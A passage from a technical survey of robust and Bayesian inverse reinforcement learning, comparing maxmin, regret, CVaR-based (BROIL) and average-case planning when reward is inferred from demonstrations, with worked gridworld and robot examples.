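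The two-route example shows that the limit cannot be tightened. With a tolerance of 10, λ must be at least 1/3, so the top route's worst case is 80 and the bottom route's is still 90, a gain of exactly 10.

The agent's possible loss from departing has no similar limit. With a tolerance of 0.1, the maxmin robot in the three-cell corridor switches off at once, because doing so raises its worst case from −0.1 to 0. If dust is really worth 0.5, the robot gives up the 0.45 that the expert would have earned to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. If dust is worth 1, it gives up 0.9. A larger tolerance makes departing potentially more useful, but the tolerance should reflect a real belief that the expert makes mistakes of that size.

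In a new environment the argument fails at its second step, because the expert was shown to be nearly optimal only in the old one. For example, if the expert chose grass over gravel, and the agent knows that grass is worth −0.1 and the tolerance is zero, it can infer that gravel is worth between −1 and −0.15. Now suppose the agent can cross a new field over either thirty cells of grass or one of grass and two of gravel. Sticking to grass, as the expert did, gives a total reward of −3, while the gravel route gives at least −2.1. The agent gains at least 0.9 by departing from the expert's habit, even though the expert made no mistake.

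### Improving on a baseline

A hospital or business that already has a working policy faces a related choice. It can keep that policy, called the baseline, or switch to one that looks better on limited data. Research on safe policy improvement looks for new policies that are very likely to do no worse than the baseline. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, assume that the reward is known and the transition probabilities are uncertain. They solve

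$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big)$$

where ρ is the return, π_B is the baseline and Ξ is the set of plausible transition probabilities. The baseline itself scores zero, so the solution can't be worse than the baseline as long as the true probabilities lie in Ξ.

An older test accepts a new policy only if its worst return is at least as high as the baseline's best. Petrik and colleagues consider an example with two possible environments, where the baseline earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The baseline itself fails this test. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and the test rejects it even though it is never worse than the baseline. A second alternative earns 2 and 2. Each alternative improves on the baseline in only one environment, so neither guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by coin toss gains 0.5 on average in both environments.

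Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst transition probabilities for a given policy. Petrik and colleagues suggest an approximation that treats the transitions after the baseline's own actions as known exactly, since the data usually come from running the baseline. This turns the problem into a robust MDP that can be solved quickly. Uncertain rewards are easier to handle because the margin w · (μ − μ_E), like the return, is linear in the weights.

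Later methods decide action by action whether there is enough evidence to depart. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) sets two numbers, an allowed loss ζ and a small failure probability δ, and requires

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi)\ge\rho(\pi_B)-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The SPIBB algorithm counts how often each combination of state and action appears in the data. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline did. It gives the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those with enough data. The formal guarantee needs a lot of data for every combination, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so in practice the threshold may be lower than the theory requires.

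*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) learns a policy that can abstain, and uses the baseline's choice when it does. It then checks on separate data whether the combined policy is better than the baseline, and keeps the baseline if it cannot confirm an improvement. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its rate of wrongly certifying an improvement stayed at or below 5%.

In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend the idea to neural networks that learn while acting. They prove that the policy keeps improving if each update stays within a certain neighbourhood of the current policy, and their algorithm matched or beat the widely used PPO on a set of 57 Atari games. Because each update is compared with the policy just before it, many small improvements can lead far from where training began. A designer who wants the agent to stay near an expert has to measure the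 distance from the expert instead, as language-model training often does with a penalty.

All these guarantees depend on the reward being correct. If the corridor's designer forgets about vases and rewards only dust removal, safe policy improvement would certify the vase-breaking policy as better than the expert's. More data would make this result more reliable under the specified reward, but the policy would still break vases.

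One could instead require the agent to do at least as well as the expert under every consistent reward. But if the tolerance is positive and no weights are known in advance, the agent would have to match the expert's feature counts exactly, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. This is because sufficiently small weights are always consistent, and if the feature counts differ at all, the expert does better under some of these weights.

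This requirement is more useful if it allows some loss, ζ. The agent can then maximise its worst-case return while never falling more than ζ below the expert under any consistent reward. In the two-route example with ζ = 5, it must take the top route at least half the time, and its best worst-case return is 80. In the corridor with a tolerance of 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the robot can switch off at once in at most one run in nine, because switching off could lose 0.9. It can therefore no longer protect its worst-case return by never cleaning. The new requirement is linear in the feature counts, so the methods already used to compute the maxmin policy can include it.

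### Choosing a yardstick

If the expert is good and the agent works in the same setting, measuring the agent's margin over the expert is the safer default. The agent can gain at most ε by departing, and copying preserves what the expert knew that the features and weights don't fully capture. If the expert is careless but the designer is sure which features are good or bad, Syed and Schapire's game can improve on the demonstration, preferably with a separate limit on serious harms such as broken vases. BROIL, a Bayesian method, also lets the designer choose between return and regret against the expert.

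In a new environment, the agent usually can't use the margin over the expert, because nobody has seen what the expert would do there. It can still use the worst-case return or the regret against the best policy, which treat unfamiliar features very differently. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a route across six cells of grass and two of unfamiliar water and a detour across twelve cells of grass. With grass worth −0.1 per cell, the maxmin agent always takes the detour. But the detour loses 2.6 relative to crossing if water is worth 1, while crossing loses only 1.4 relative to the detour if water is worth −1. A minimax-regret agent therefore crosses the water with probability 0.65. If the designer rules out positive values for water, the probability is still 0.3.

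Minimax regret is also harder to compute. The best policy changes with the reward, so finding the reward that causes the most regret is no longer a linear program and may require checking a huge number of corners of P_R. Minimax regret suits problems where missing an opportunity is as bad as suffering a loss of the same size. If the water might short-circuit the robot, it is better to maximize the worst-case return, provided the designer has also given the agent a reason to set out.

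## Is guarding against the worst possible reward too cautious?

A maxmin agent treats every new feature as if it had the lowest weight the designer allows. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue that this caution suits some jobs much better than others. A self-driving car that detects a strange object in the road should slow down or change lanes. A vacuuming robot that meets a new floor pattern can usually carry on, because a mistake would do little harm. If it avoids all new red flooring in case the flooring is lava, it won't get much cleaning done. Brown and colleagues add that even in dangerous settings, an agent that plans only for unlikely disasters can behave absurdly, like a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

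They also think an agent that considers only its average return takes too much risk for medicine or driving. They instead give each possible reward a probability and let the designer decide how much the bad possibilities count. The lava example comes from earlier work that also used probabilities but still planned for the worst case.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, starts from a reward function that a designer has written, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour. The designer wrote the reward with a particular training environment in mind, so the robot should treat it as evidence of what she wants there, not as a definition of what she wants everywhere. Suppose she tests the robot only on grass and dirt and leaves the weight of lava at zero. A weight of −10 would have produced the same behaviour in her tests,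 so the robot can learn nothing about lava from her choice.

Write w̃ for the written weights, μ̃ for the feature counts of the behaviour they produce in training, and w for a candidate for the true weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\ \propto\ \exp(\kappa\,w\cdot\tilde\mu)$$

where κ is larger for a more careful designer. In words, she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to training behaviour that she values highly. Bayes' rule then reverses the inference. The robot starts with a prior, which is a probability for each w before it sees w̃, multiplies it by P(w̃ | w), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior.

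The calculation is slow because the robot has to compare w̃ with every other reward the designer could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. One shortcut is to compare w̃ with only a sample of these rewards. Another is to work out how the robot would behave in training under w̃, pretend that an expert demonstrated this behaviour κ times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

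Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland, with dirt and grass on the training map and 5% lava on the test map. Robots that used the posterior and planned cautiously entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava feature and only 50 raw sensor readings per cell. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

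In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training. On the test map, some cells registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The literal robot went to these cells, while the cautious one went to a target that registered as such on both sensors.

The experiment measured only the share of runs that touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Lava also covered just one cell in twenty, and avoiding it probably took a small detour at most. The results therefore don't show how much performance the robot gives up by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava in this way would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

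### Worst case by step or by route

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample sets of reward weights from the posterior and plan for the worst set, which they choose either once for the whole route or separately at each step. The objection by Huang and colleagues that such planning may be too pessimistic applies best to the step-by-step version, which can combine the worst weights from different sampled rewards. The whole-route version uses one set of weights throughout, as Huang and colleagues do, but it looks for a single best route and so cannot hedge by choosing randomly between routes.

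In preliminary tests, the step-by-step version was much more reliable at avoiding lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because they had only a limited sample of rewards. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar terrains whose weights are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1. In a sample of 100 rewards, each terrain will almost certainly have a weight below −0.8 at least once. But only one reward in a thousand has all three weights below −0.8, so there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none. The whole-route version would then underestimate how bad the route could be. The step-by-step version makes up for the missing rewards by combining the worst weight for each terrain. Huang and colleagues don't need this correction because they search the whole set of consistent rewards instead of a sample.

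Worst-case planning also depends on which behaviour counts as zero. If an action, such as doing nothing, scores zero under every sampled reward, a maxmin agent will choose it unless some other action is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by subtracting the feature counts from training. They suspect this worked because their test maps were similar to the training map. A robot in a very different place might have no way to behave as it did in training.

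### Turning demonstrations into probabilities

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, calculates a posterior from an expert's demonstrations. It assumes a Boltzmann expert, who makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often. If D is the list of states and actions in the demonstrations, then

$$P(w\mid D)\ \propto\ P(w)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp(Q_w(s,a)/\beta)}{\sum_b \exp(Q_w(s,b)/\beta)}$$

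Here Q_w is the return from each action under w, β is the expert's noise level as before, and each fraction is the probability that the expert would choose the demonstrated action if w were correct.

In the field where the expert crosses four cells of grass instead of one of grass and two of gravel, suppose we know that grass is worth −0.5 and initially think gravel is equally likely to be worth −1 or −0.5. With β = 0.5, the expert takes the grass with probability 0.73 if gravel is worth −1 and 0.27 if it is worth −0.5. After we see the expert take the grass once, the probability that gravel is worth −1 rises to 0.73, and after three times it is 0.95. With a tolerance of 0.5, both values stay in the consistent reward set and are treated alike, however often the expert repeats the choice.

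With many features, the posterior usually has no simple formula, so Brown and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible weights that spends more time at the more probable ones. It has to solve the MDP again for every set of weights it tries, which makes Bayesian IRL slow on complex tasks.

### Measuring the bad outcomes

Once we have a sample of rewards, we need a way to summarise how badly a policy might do. One option from finance is value at risk (VaR). For a confidence level α, this is the highest return that the policy reaches with probability at least α. Given ten equally likely rewards and α = 0.9, we ignore the reward under which the policy does worst and take its lowest return under the other nine.

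Suppose a shortcut returns 10 under nine sampled rewards and −20 under the tenth, while a safe path always returns 5. The shortcut's VaR is 10, higher than the safe path's 5, and it would still be 10 if the bad return were −20,000. VaR is therefore a poor measure when the concern is a rare disaster.

VaR is also hard to optimise. Imagine a second shortcut with the same returns, except that a different reward makes it bad. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the shortcuts, it gets −5 under each of the two bad rewards. We can ignore only one of these rewards, so the VaR of the coin toss is −5, although each shortcut alone has a VaR of 10. An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps may therefore get stuck, because the policies between two good ones can score worse than either. Finding the best policy amounts to deciding which rewards to ignore. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95,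 there are about 10^171 ways to choose the 100 to leave out. Brown and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst few per cent of the rewards. For the worst 10%, it is −20 for either shortcut and −5 for the coin toss, so hedging improves the score. We can write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_\sigma\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i\max(0,\ \sigma-X_i)\Big)$$

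where X_i is the policy's return under reward i, p_i is that reward's probability, and σ is a trial threshold. The sum is the average amount by which returns fall short of σ. For a single shortcut with σ = 10, only the bad return falls short, by 30. The average shortfall is 3, and dividing it by 0.1 gives 30, so the formula gives 10 − 30 = −20. This form has no misleading peaks, and a linear program can maximise it.

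### A dial between the average and the worst

Brown and colleagues call their method BROIL. It chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\cdot\text{mean return}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$$

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent maximizes only its average return, and at λ = 0 it maximizes only its return under the worst few per cent of rewards.

In the example, the shortcut has a mean return of 7 and a CVaR of −20 over the worst 10%, while the safe path scores 5 on both. The agent takes the shortcut if 7λ − 20(1 − λ) exceeds 5, so λ must be greater than 25/27, or about 0.93. Mixing the two routes doesn't help, because the mean and the CVaR both change in proportion to the probability of taking the shortcut.

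| Shortcut's return under the bad reward | Mean | CVaR, worst 10% | BROIL takes the shortcut if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | λ is above 0.56 |
| −20 | 7 | −20 | λ is above 0.93 |
| −40 | 5 | −40 | never |

A maxmin agent takes the safe path in all three rows. In the top row, as with the vacuuming robot, the worst result is a wasted trip, and the agent gives up an average of 4 to avoid it.

The result also depends on what fraction of the rewards we count as bad. If we average over the worst 20% instead, the CVaR of the shortcut in the middle row rises to −5 and the threshold for λ falls to 0.83. If we average over the worst half, the threshold is 0.33. The designer has to choose both λ and this fraction, and can't infer either from the demonstrations.

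To turn BROIL into a linear program, let ψ_i be the policy's return under sampled reward i, and add one unknown z_i for its shortfall below σ:

$$\max_{x,\,\sigma,\,z}\ \lambda\sum_i p_i\psi_i+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

$$z_i\ge\sigma-\psi_i,\qquad z_i\ge 0\quad\text{for every } i$$

The unknown x is the agent's occupancy measure, which must satisfy the same flow equations as before. Each ψ_i is linear in x, so the whole problem is linear. Given a sample of rewards, a laptop solved it on a 60 × 60 grid in about two minutes. For tasks too large for a linear program, a later version called PG-BROIL improves the policy by gradient steps.

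Because each ψ_i is an average over runs, BROIL protects against being wrong about the reward, but not against an unlucky run even when the reward is right. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

### BROIL's two tests

The first test uses no expert demonstrations. An agent maintains factory machines that age through four states, and in each state it can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and the risk grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior over these costs and used the worst 1% for the CVaR. The agent never replaces parts at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always does so in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases while slightly lowering the average return.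 The test takes the prior as given, so it shows that adjusting λ works when the prior is right.

In the other test, an agent learns from one demonstration on a grid of red and white cells, without knowing the weight of each colour in the reward. The expert crosses only white cells on the way to the exit and never visits the top right corner, where the quickest way out crosses red. The agent has to decide what to do there too. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and calculated the CVaR from the worst 5%.

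The robust version of BROIL scores a policy by its return, and the baseline-regret version scores it by how much that return exceeds the demonstration's. At λ = 0, the baseline-regret agent avoided red cells, but the robust agent took a shortcut through one.

To see why in a smaller example, suppose the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red, and the detour crosses five white cells. The expert started somewhere else and also crossed five white cells. Under reward A, each white cell is worth −0.1 and each red cell −1. Under reward B, each white cell is worth −0.7 and each red cell −0.8.

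| Route | Return under A | Return under B | Worst return | Worst margin over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Detour | −0.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0 |

The robust agent guards mainly against reward B, under which every cell carries a penalty and a long walk is the worst mistake. But the expert also does badly under B, so subtracting the expert's return removes most of that concern. The remaining risk is that red is much worse than white, as it is under A, so the baseline-regret agent takes the detour. A designer who expects a cautious agent to avoid what the expert avoided should therefore choose the baseline-regret version.

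The robust agent also acted differently from the demonstration in one of the states the expert had visited. Brown and colleagues explain that their Bayesian IRL model allows for the expert to make occasional mistakes. When they assumed a less noisy expert, the robust agent matched all the demonstrated actions.

Both versions of BROIL beat two older methods on average return and in the worst cases. One was maximum entropy IRL, which matches the expert's feature counts while keeping the policy as random as possible. The other was Syed and colleagues' linear program, which Brown and colleagues modified to work without information about which features are good. Without that information, the program can only try to match the expert's feature counts, so it was a weak baseline. Brown and colleagues also scored every policy on the posterior, which BROIL optimises, so we would expect BROIL to do better.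 They did not run Huang and colleagues' algorithm, so the test doesn't show how much return a maxmin agent would have lost.

### Planning for the average reward

Lazzati and Metelli favour relying entirely on the average case when the designer has no information beyond the demonstrations. They judge a policy by its regret against the best policy for each reward, and they sort existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward that fits the demonstrations and act as if it were correct. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret, and average-case methods minimise the average regret. Lazzati and Metelli consider the best case too optimistic and the worst case potentially too conservative.

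Worst-case regret also has the two technical problems described earlier. It can be infinite for every policy if rewards can be scaled up without limit, and it is hard to compute once the weights are confined to a box. Huang and colleagues avoid the second problem because they use the worst return instead of regret.

Average regret is much easier to handle. If each reward w has probability p(w), the average regret is

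$$\sum_w p(w)\Big(\max_{\mu'}w\cdot\mu'-w\cdot\mu\Big)=\text{constant}-\Big(\sum_w p(w)\,w\Big)\cdot\mu$$

The best return for each reward doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so it only adds a constant to the average regret. The agent can therefore minimise average regret by finding the best policy for the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli treat this as an advantage, since ordinary planning methods can find that policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the same fact as a reason not to plan this way, because the agent then ignores the uncertainty it inferred. In the shortcut example, an average-case agent takes the shortcut as long as the bad return is above −40.

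### Choosing a prior

An average-case agent needs a prior, and the obvious choice is to make every set of rewards in the box equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others. In their example, an agent in room 1 can stay there or move to room 2, where both of its actions keep it there. Each of the four choices has its own reward, drawn independently from −1 to 1. For a very patient agent, staying in room 1 is best only if its reward is higher than both rewards in room 2, which happens one time in three. So before the agent sees any demonstration, the prior makes the expert twice as likely to move as to stay.

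Lazzati and Metelli call this a bias because they think someone with no information should consider every deterministic policy equally likely. But someone who believed the four rewards were independent should expect the room with more options to be better more often. A prior that treats all rewards alike cannot in general also treat all policies alike, so the designer has to choose between the two.

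Lazzati and Metelli choose to treat policies alike. In place of the box, they limit how high or low the best return from each state can be and how much worse the other actions can be. They then average all the rewards that fit the expert and respect these limits, and they call the result the reward centroid. For an optimal expert with one fixed action per state, it has a simple form after rescaling:

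| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visited by the expert | The expert's action | 1 |
| Visited by the expert | Any other action | 0 |
| Not in the demonstrations | Any action | 1/A, where A is the number of actions |

If the expert maximises return plus a bonus for unpredictability, the centroid is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. The agent can estimate these probabilities from recordings without knowing the transition probabilities in the expert's environment. If the expert instead always takes the same action in a given state, and visits 100 states with a chance of at least 5% each per run, about 152 sufficiently long recordings are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

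In their simulations, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of every movement action on a 10 × 10 grid. An agent that planned with the centroid tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. It behaved much like an agent they had designed to copy the expert's occupancy measure as closely as possible. The simulations are illustrations with no known true reward, so they don't show whether the expert would have approved of the result.

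There are two reasons to doubt it. First, the centroid attaches rewards to states and actions, not to features such as dust and vases. It rewards the cleaning robot for advancing from cell 1 of the corridor, so if somebody moves the vase to cell 2, the robot still has a reason to advance and break it, as a behavioural clone would. Second, the centroid treats unfamiliar states as ordinary, so it wouldn't signal danger to an agent about to drive into lava. With two actions, a cell the expert never visited is worth 0.5 per step, which is better than a familiar cell where the agent can't do what the expert did.

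Features would fix the problem with the vase, but the designer would still need a prior for anything the expert never encountered. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the Lavaland work, assumes only that the designer has a prior over true rewards and can approximately compute a posterior. Having a prior is a substantial assumption, because the choice of prior can change the agent's route. In the earlier example, the agent can cross six cells of grass and two of unfamiliar water, or take a detour across twelve cells of grass, with each grass cell worth −0.1. The demonstrations contain no information about water. If the prior makes every weight for water from −1 to 1 equally likely, the direct route has a mean return of −0.6 and the detour returns −1.2. A BROIL agent that averages over the worst 10% crosses the water if λ is above 2/3. If the prior is instead uniform from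 −1 to 0, the direct route's mean return is −1.6, and the agent takes the detour at every setting of λ.

### What a posterior can miss

A maxmin agent takes the detour under both priors, because it uses only the lower limit of −1. Huang and colleagues say their approach achieves a similar goal to inverse reward design without assuming any distribution over rewards, and is arguably more robust. The designer still has to set the lower limit, and the maxmin agent is unprotected if that limit is too high. A Bayesian agent's designer has to specify the limits and also how likely each value between them is.

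Sampling adds another risk. Suppose the posterior gives a probability of one in 10,000 to a reward under which some policy returns −1,000. A sample of 2,000 independent rewards has an 82% chance of missing it. Even if the sample includes it once, it is one of the 100 rewards that make up the worst 5%, so it lowers the CVaR by only about 10. If the reward belongs to the consistent set, a maxmin agent will instead treat the policy as though it returned −1,000.

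Brown and colleagues could reply that the CVaR should discount such a reward. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,000 lowers the expected return by only 0.1, and an agent that avoids every such risk will rarely do anything useful. This is a good reply if the probability comes from evidence, such as many demonstrations in which an expert crossed the terrain. If the expert never encountered the terrain, that probability comes from the prior alone, and few designers could justify a prior that precisely. The case for maxmin is therefore strongest where harm could be severe and the demonstrations contain no information about it. For familiar features, or where the worst outcome is minor, such as a dirty floor, the Bayesian methods make better use of the demonstrations.

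A designer can also combine the two approaches by maximising the mean return over the posterior while requiring the return to stay above a fixed floor under every consistent reward. The mean return and the floor constraints are linear in the occupancy measure, so a linear program can handle them together. In the shortcut example with a floor of 0, the agent can take the shortcut every time if the bad return is 0, as for the vacuuming robot. If the bad return is −20, it can take the shortcut in at most one run in five. The prior then affects only the choice among policies that meet the floor. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues test this combination.

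## What if the demonstrations are imperfect, few or incomplete?

The maxmin guarantee fails if the tolerance ε is so small that the consistent reward set excludes the true reward weights, and the designer has to choose ε without knowing how much reward the expert lost.

### Choosing the wrong tolerance

The expert crossed four cells of grass instead of one of grass and two of gravel. That choice implies 3g − 2v ≥ −ε, where g and v are the weights of grass and gravel. Suppose the agent knows that gravel has weight −0.4 but doesn't know that grass has weight −0.6. The expert's route earned −2.4 and the other would have earned −1.4, so the expert's mistake lowered its reward by 1. The agent must cross either ten cells of grass or twelve of gravel, and it knows that the gravel would earn −4.8.

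| Tolerance | Lowest possible weight of grass | Worst case for ten cells of grass | Agent's choice | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.27 | −2.7 | Grass | −6 |
| 0.5 | −0.43 | −4.3 | Grass | −6 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −6 | Gravel | −4.8 |
| 2.2 | −1 | −10 | Gravel | −4.8 |

In the first two rows, the tolerance is too small to include the true weight of grass. The agent treats the expert's error as evidence that grass is fairly harmless, so its guarantee is false.

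A tolerance that is too large makes the agent needlessly cautious. If grass were really worth −0.3, the expert would have lost only 0.1. An agent with a tolerance of 1 would still choose the gravel, which earns 1.8 less than the grass. With a tolerance of 2.2, the agent learns nothing about grass from the demonstration.

If the agent knows no weights in advance, setting the tolerance too small does limited damage as long as the tolerance is positive. For example, if the expert's true loss is twice the tolerance, halving the true weights halves that loss, so the halved weights are consistent with the demonstrations. The maxmin policy's return under the halved weights is therefore at least the worst case the agent calculated, and its true loss is at most twice the calculated loss. There is no such limit when the tolerance is zero.

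In their 2026 paper on imperfect demonstrators, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous tolerance and gradually lowering it while monitoring performance on a validation test. This requires an independent way to judge performance, such as a person who rates a few runs. The designer can't just lower the tolerance until no rewards remain, because a constant reward passes their test at any tolerance.

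### Learning from weaker experts

An imperfect expert can still be informative if we know roughly how imperfect they are. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an optimal expert alongside weaker ones, such as professional drivers and trainees on a racing team. For each weaker expert, the designer specifies a limit ξ on how far their return falls below the optimal expert's from any state.

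Metelli and colleagues pointed out that an optimal expert shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Demonstrations from a weaker expert help with this if we know the most that expert can lose. Suppose two actions have rewards between 0 and 1, and the optimal expert takes the first. That rules out half of all pairs of rewards. If a weaker expert takes the second action and we know this loses at most 0.5, the first action can't be better by more than 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the remaining pairs.

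If the weaker expert takes the second action only one time in ten, their average loss is a tenth of the difference between the actions. The same limit of 0.5 on the average loss then allows a difference of up to 5, so it rules out nothing. A weaker expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one doesn't help either.

The designer also needs a reason to believe the limit, and a limit that is easy to justify may be too loose to help. In examples from Poiani and colleagues, the optimal expert uses a discount factor of 0.95, so no policy can lose more than 20. If a weaker expert has the same goals but plans with a discount factor of 0.94, the limit is about 6.7. At 0.9 the limit is 20, so the weaker expert's behaviour rules out nothing.

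The theory also covers experts known to be worse than optimal by at least a certain amount. Knowing this would rule out constant rewards, including the all-zero reward, because all experts do equally well under them.

These extra constraints require more data, because the observer has to estimate what each weaker expert does. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the set is never easier than with the optimal expert alone, and it can be much harder if a weaker expert rarely takes some actions.

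### When no demonstrator is optimal

Kim and colleagues use demonstrators who need not be optimal, each with a declared tolerance for suboptimality. They keep only the rewards consistent with every demonstrator, much as Huang and colleagues do with several experts. They then examine how close this set of rewards is to the set an optimal demonstrator would give.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of remaining rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when, under some remaining reward, the new demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than their tolerance. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. The set shrinks if the tolerance is below the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs nobody has tried before, divided by the number of pairs already seen. With 400 pairs seen and a fifth of the demonstrator's time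 spent on new ones, the tolerance must be below 0.0005. Their gridworld test uses a tolerance of 0.1, so it needs the exact condition.

To measure how much ambiguity is left, they use the largest shortfall that the truly optimal policy has under any remaining reward. Call this the gap. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the gap does too. Their first recovery theorem says that

$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \lVert d-d^*\rVert_1+\bar\varepsilon$$

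Here d* is the optimal policy's occupancy measure, d is the occupancy measure of any mixture of the demonstrators, and ε̄ is their average tolerance in that mixture. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. If a mixture spends 5% of its time differently from the optimal policy, that sum is 0.1, so with an average tolerance of 0.02 the gap is at most 0.12. The theorem is useful only if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour.

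The second theorem holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Suppose two demonstrators take different routes, each earning 1 less than the best route, and we set both tolerances to 1. The table shows each route's return under the true reward and three wrong ones.

| Reward | Best route | Demonstrator 1's route | Demonstrator 2's route | Unused route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 | Stays |
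| Wrong reward A | 10 | 8 | 8 | 12 | Both demonstrators rule it out |
| Wrong reward B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Demonstrator 2 rules it out |
| Wrong reward C | 7 | 10 | 10 | 4 | Stays |

Under reward A, both demonstrators' routes score 4 less than the unused route. Under reward B, the first demonstrator's route is optimal, but the second's scores 5 less. Reward C makes both routes optimal, so neither demonstration can rule it out. The theorem therefore requires demonstrators varied enough to rule out rewards like C.

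In general, write L(r, d) for how far a policy with occupancy measure d falls short of the best policy under reward r. Consider a wrong reward r̃, under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires two things of some demonstrator k. First, there must be a reward r′ that makes d* optimal and under which the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of the tolerance ε_k but doesn't exceed it. Second, the optimal policy must beat the demonstrator by more under r̃ than under r′. Then

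$$L(\tilde r,d_k)=L(\tilde r,d^*)+\tilde r\cdot(d^*-d_k)\ >\ \delta+(\varepsilon_k-\delta)=\varepsilon_k$$

so the demonstrator rules out r̃. If this works for every such r̃, the gap is at most δ. The tolerances have to be fairly accurate for this to happen. If we had set both to 5 in the example, A and B would have stayed too.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues test this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves an agent that chooses to enter it to another cell. In one version, each demonstrator knows how to use only one portal and otherwise walks. In the other, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to the twentieth, which is optimal. Each demonstrator provides 100 recordings of 40 steps each. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

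| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Intersected reward sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Intersected reward sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy IRL fits a reward to how often the demonstrators take each action. When each demonstrator knows only one portal, most of them walk past any given portal, so the method learns to favour walking past it. Intersecting the demonstrators' reward sets avoids this because a single demonstrator can rule out a reward, even if it fits all the others.

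One weakness of this measure is that a constant reward would score a perfect 0, since it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues avoid constant rewards by choosing the reward in the remaining set that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy. But the scores don't measure how well an agent trained on that reward would perform.

Kim and colleagues also test Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems. Each problem takes one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide and raise to a power. Each of five demonstrators can use one tool correctly and makes a dummy call in place of the others. They train the model to score responses, then check how often it scores the correct response higher than a response with at most one wrong call.

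Kim and colleagues' method picks the correct response 70.2% of the time on average. Maximum entropy IRL does so 32.3% of the time, which is worse than the 50% a constant reward would get. Their method improves from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five, but even with every tool covered, it gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. They did not train a model to produce responses using the learned scores.

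For large problems like this one, the method replaces the exact constraints with penalties and checks the Bellman inequalities only on recorded transitions, so an action that nobody recorded can still look better than it should. Kim and colleagues focus on theory and leave efficient implementation to later work. They acknowledge that the tolerances may be unknown in practice and that their tuning advice is a heuristic.

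The method ends by choosing one reward, but a maxmin agent could use the whole set of remaining rewards. Each new demonstrator would then either raise the agent's worst-case return or leave it unchanged, provided the tolerances are large enough to keep the true reward in the set.

### How many recordings are enough?

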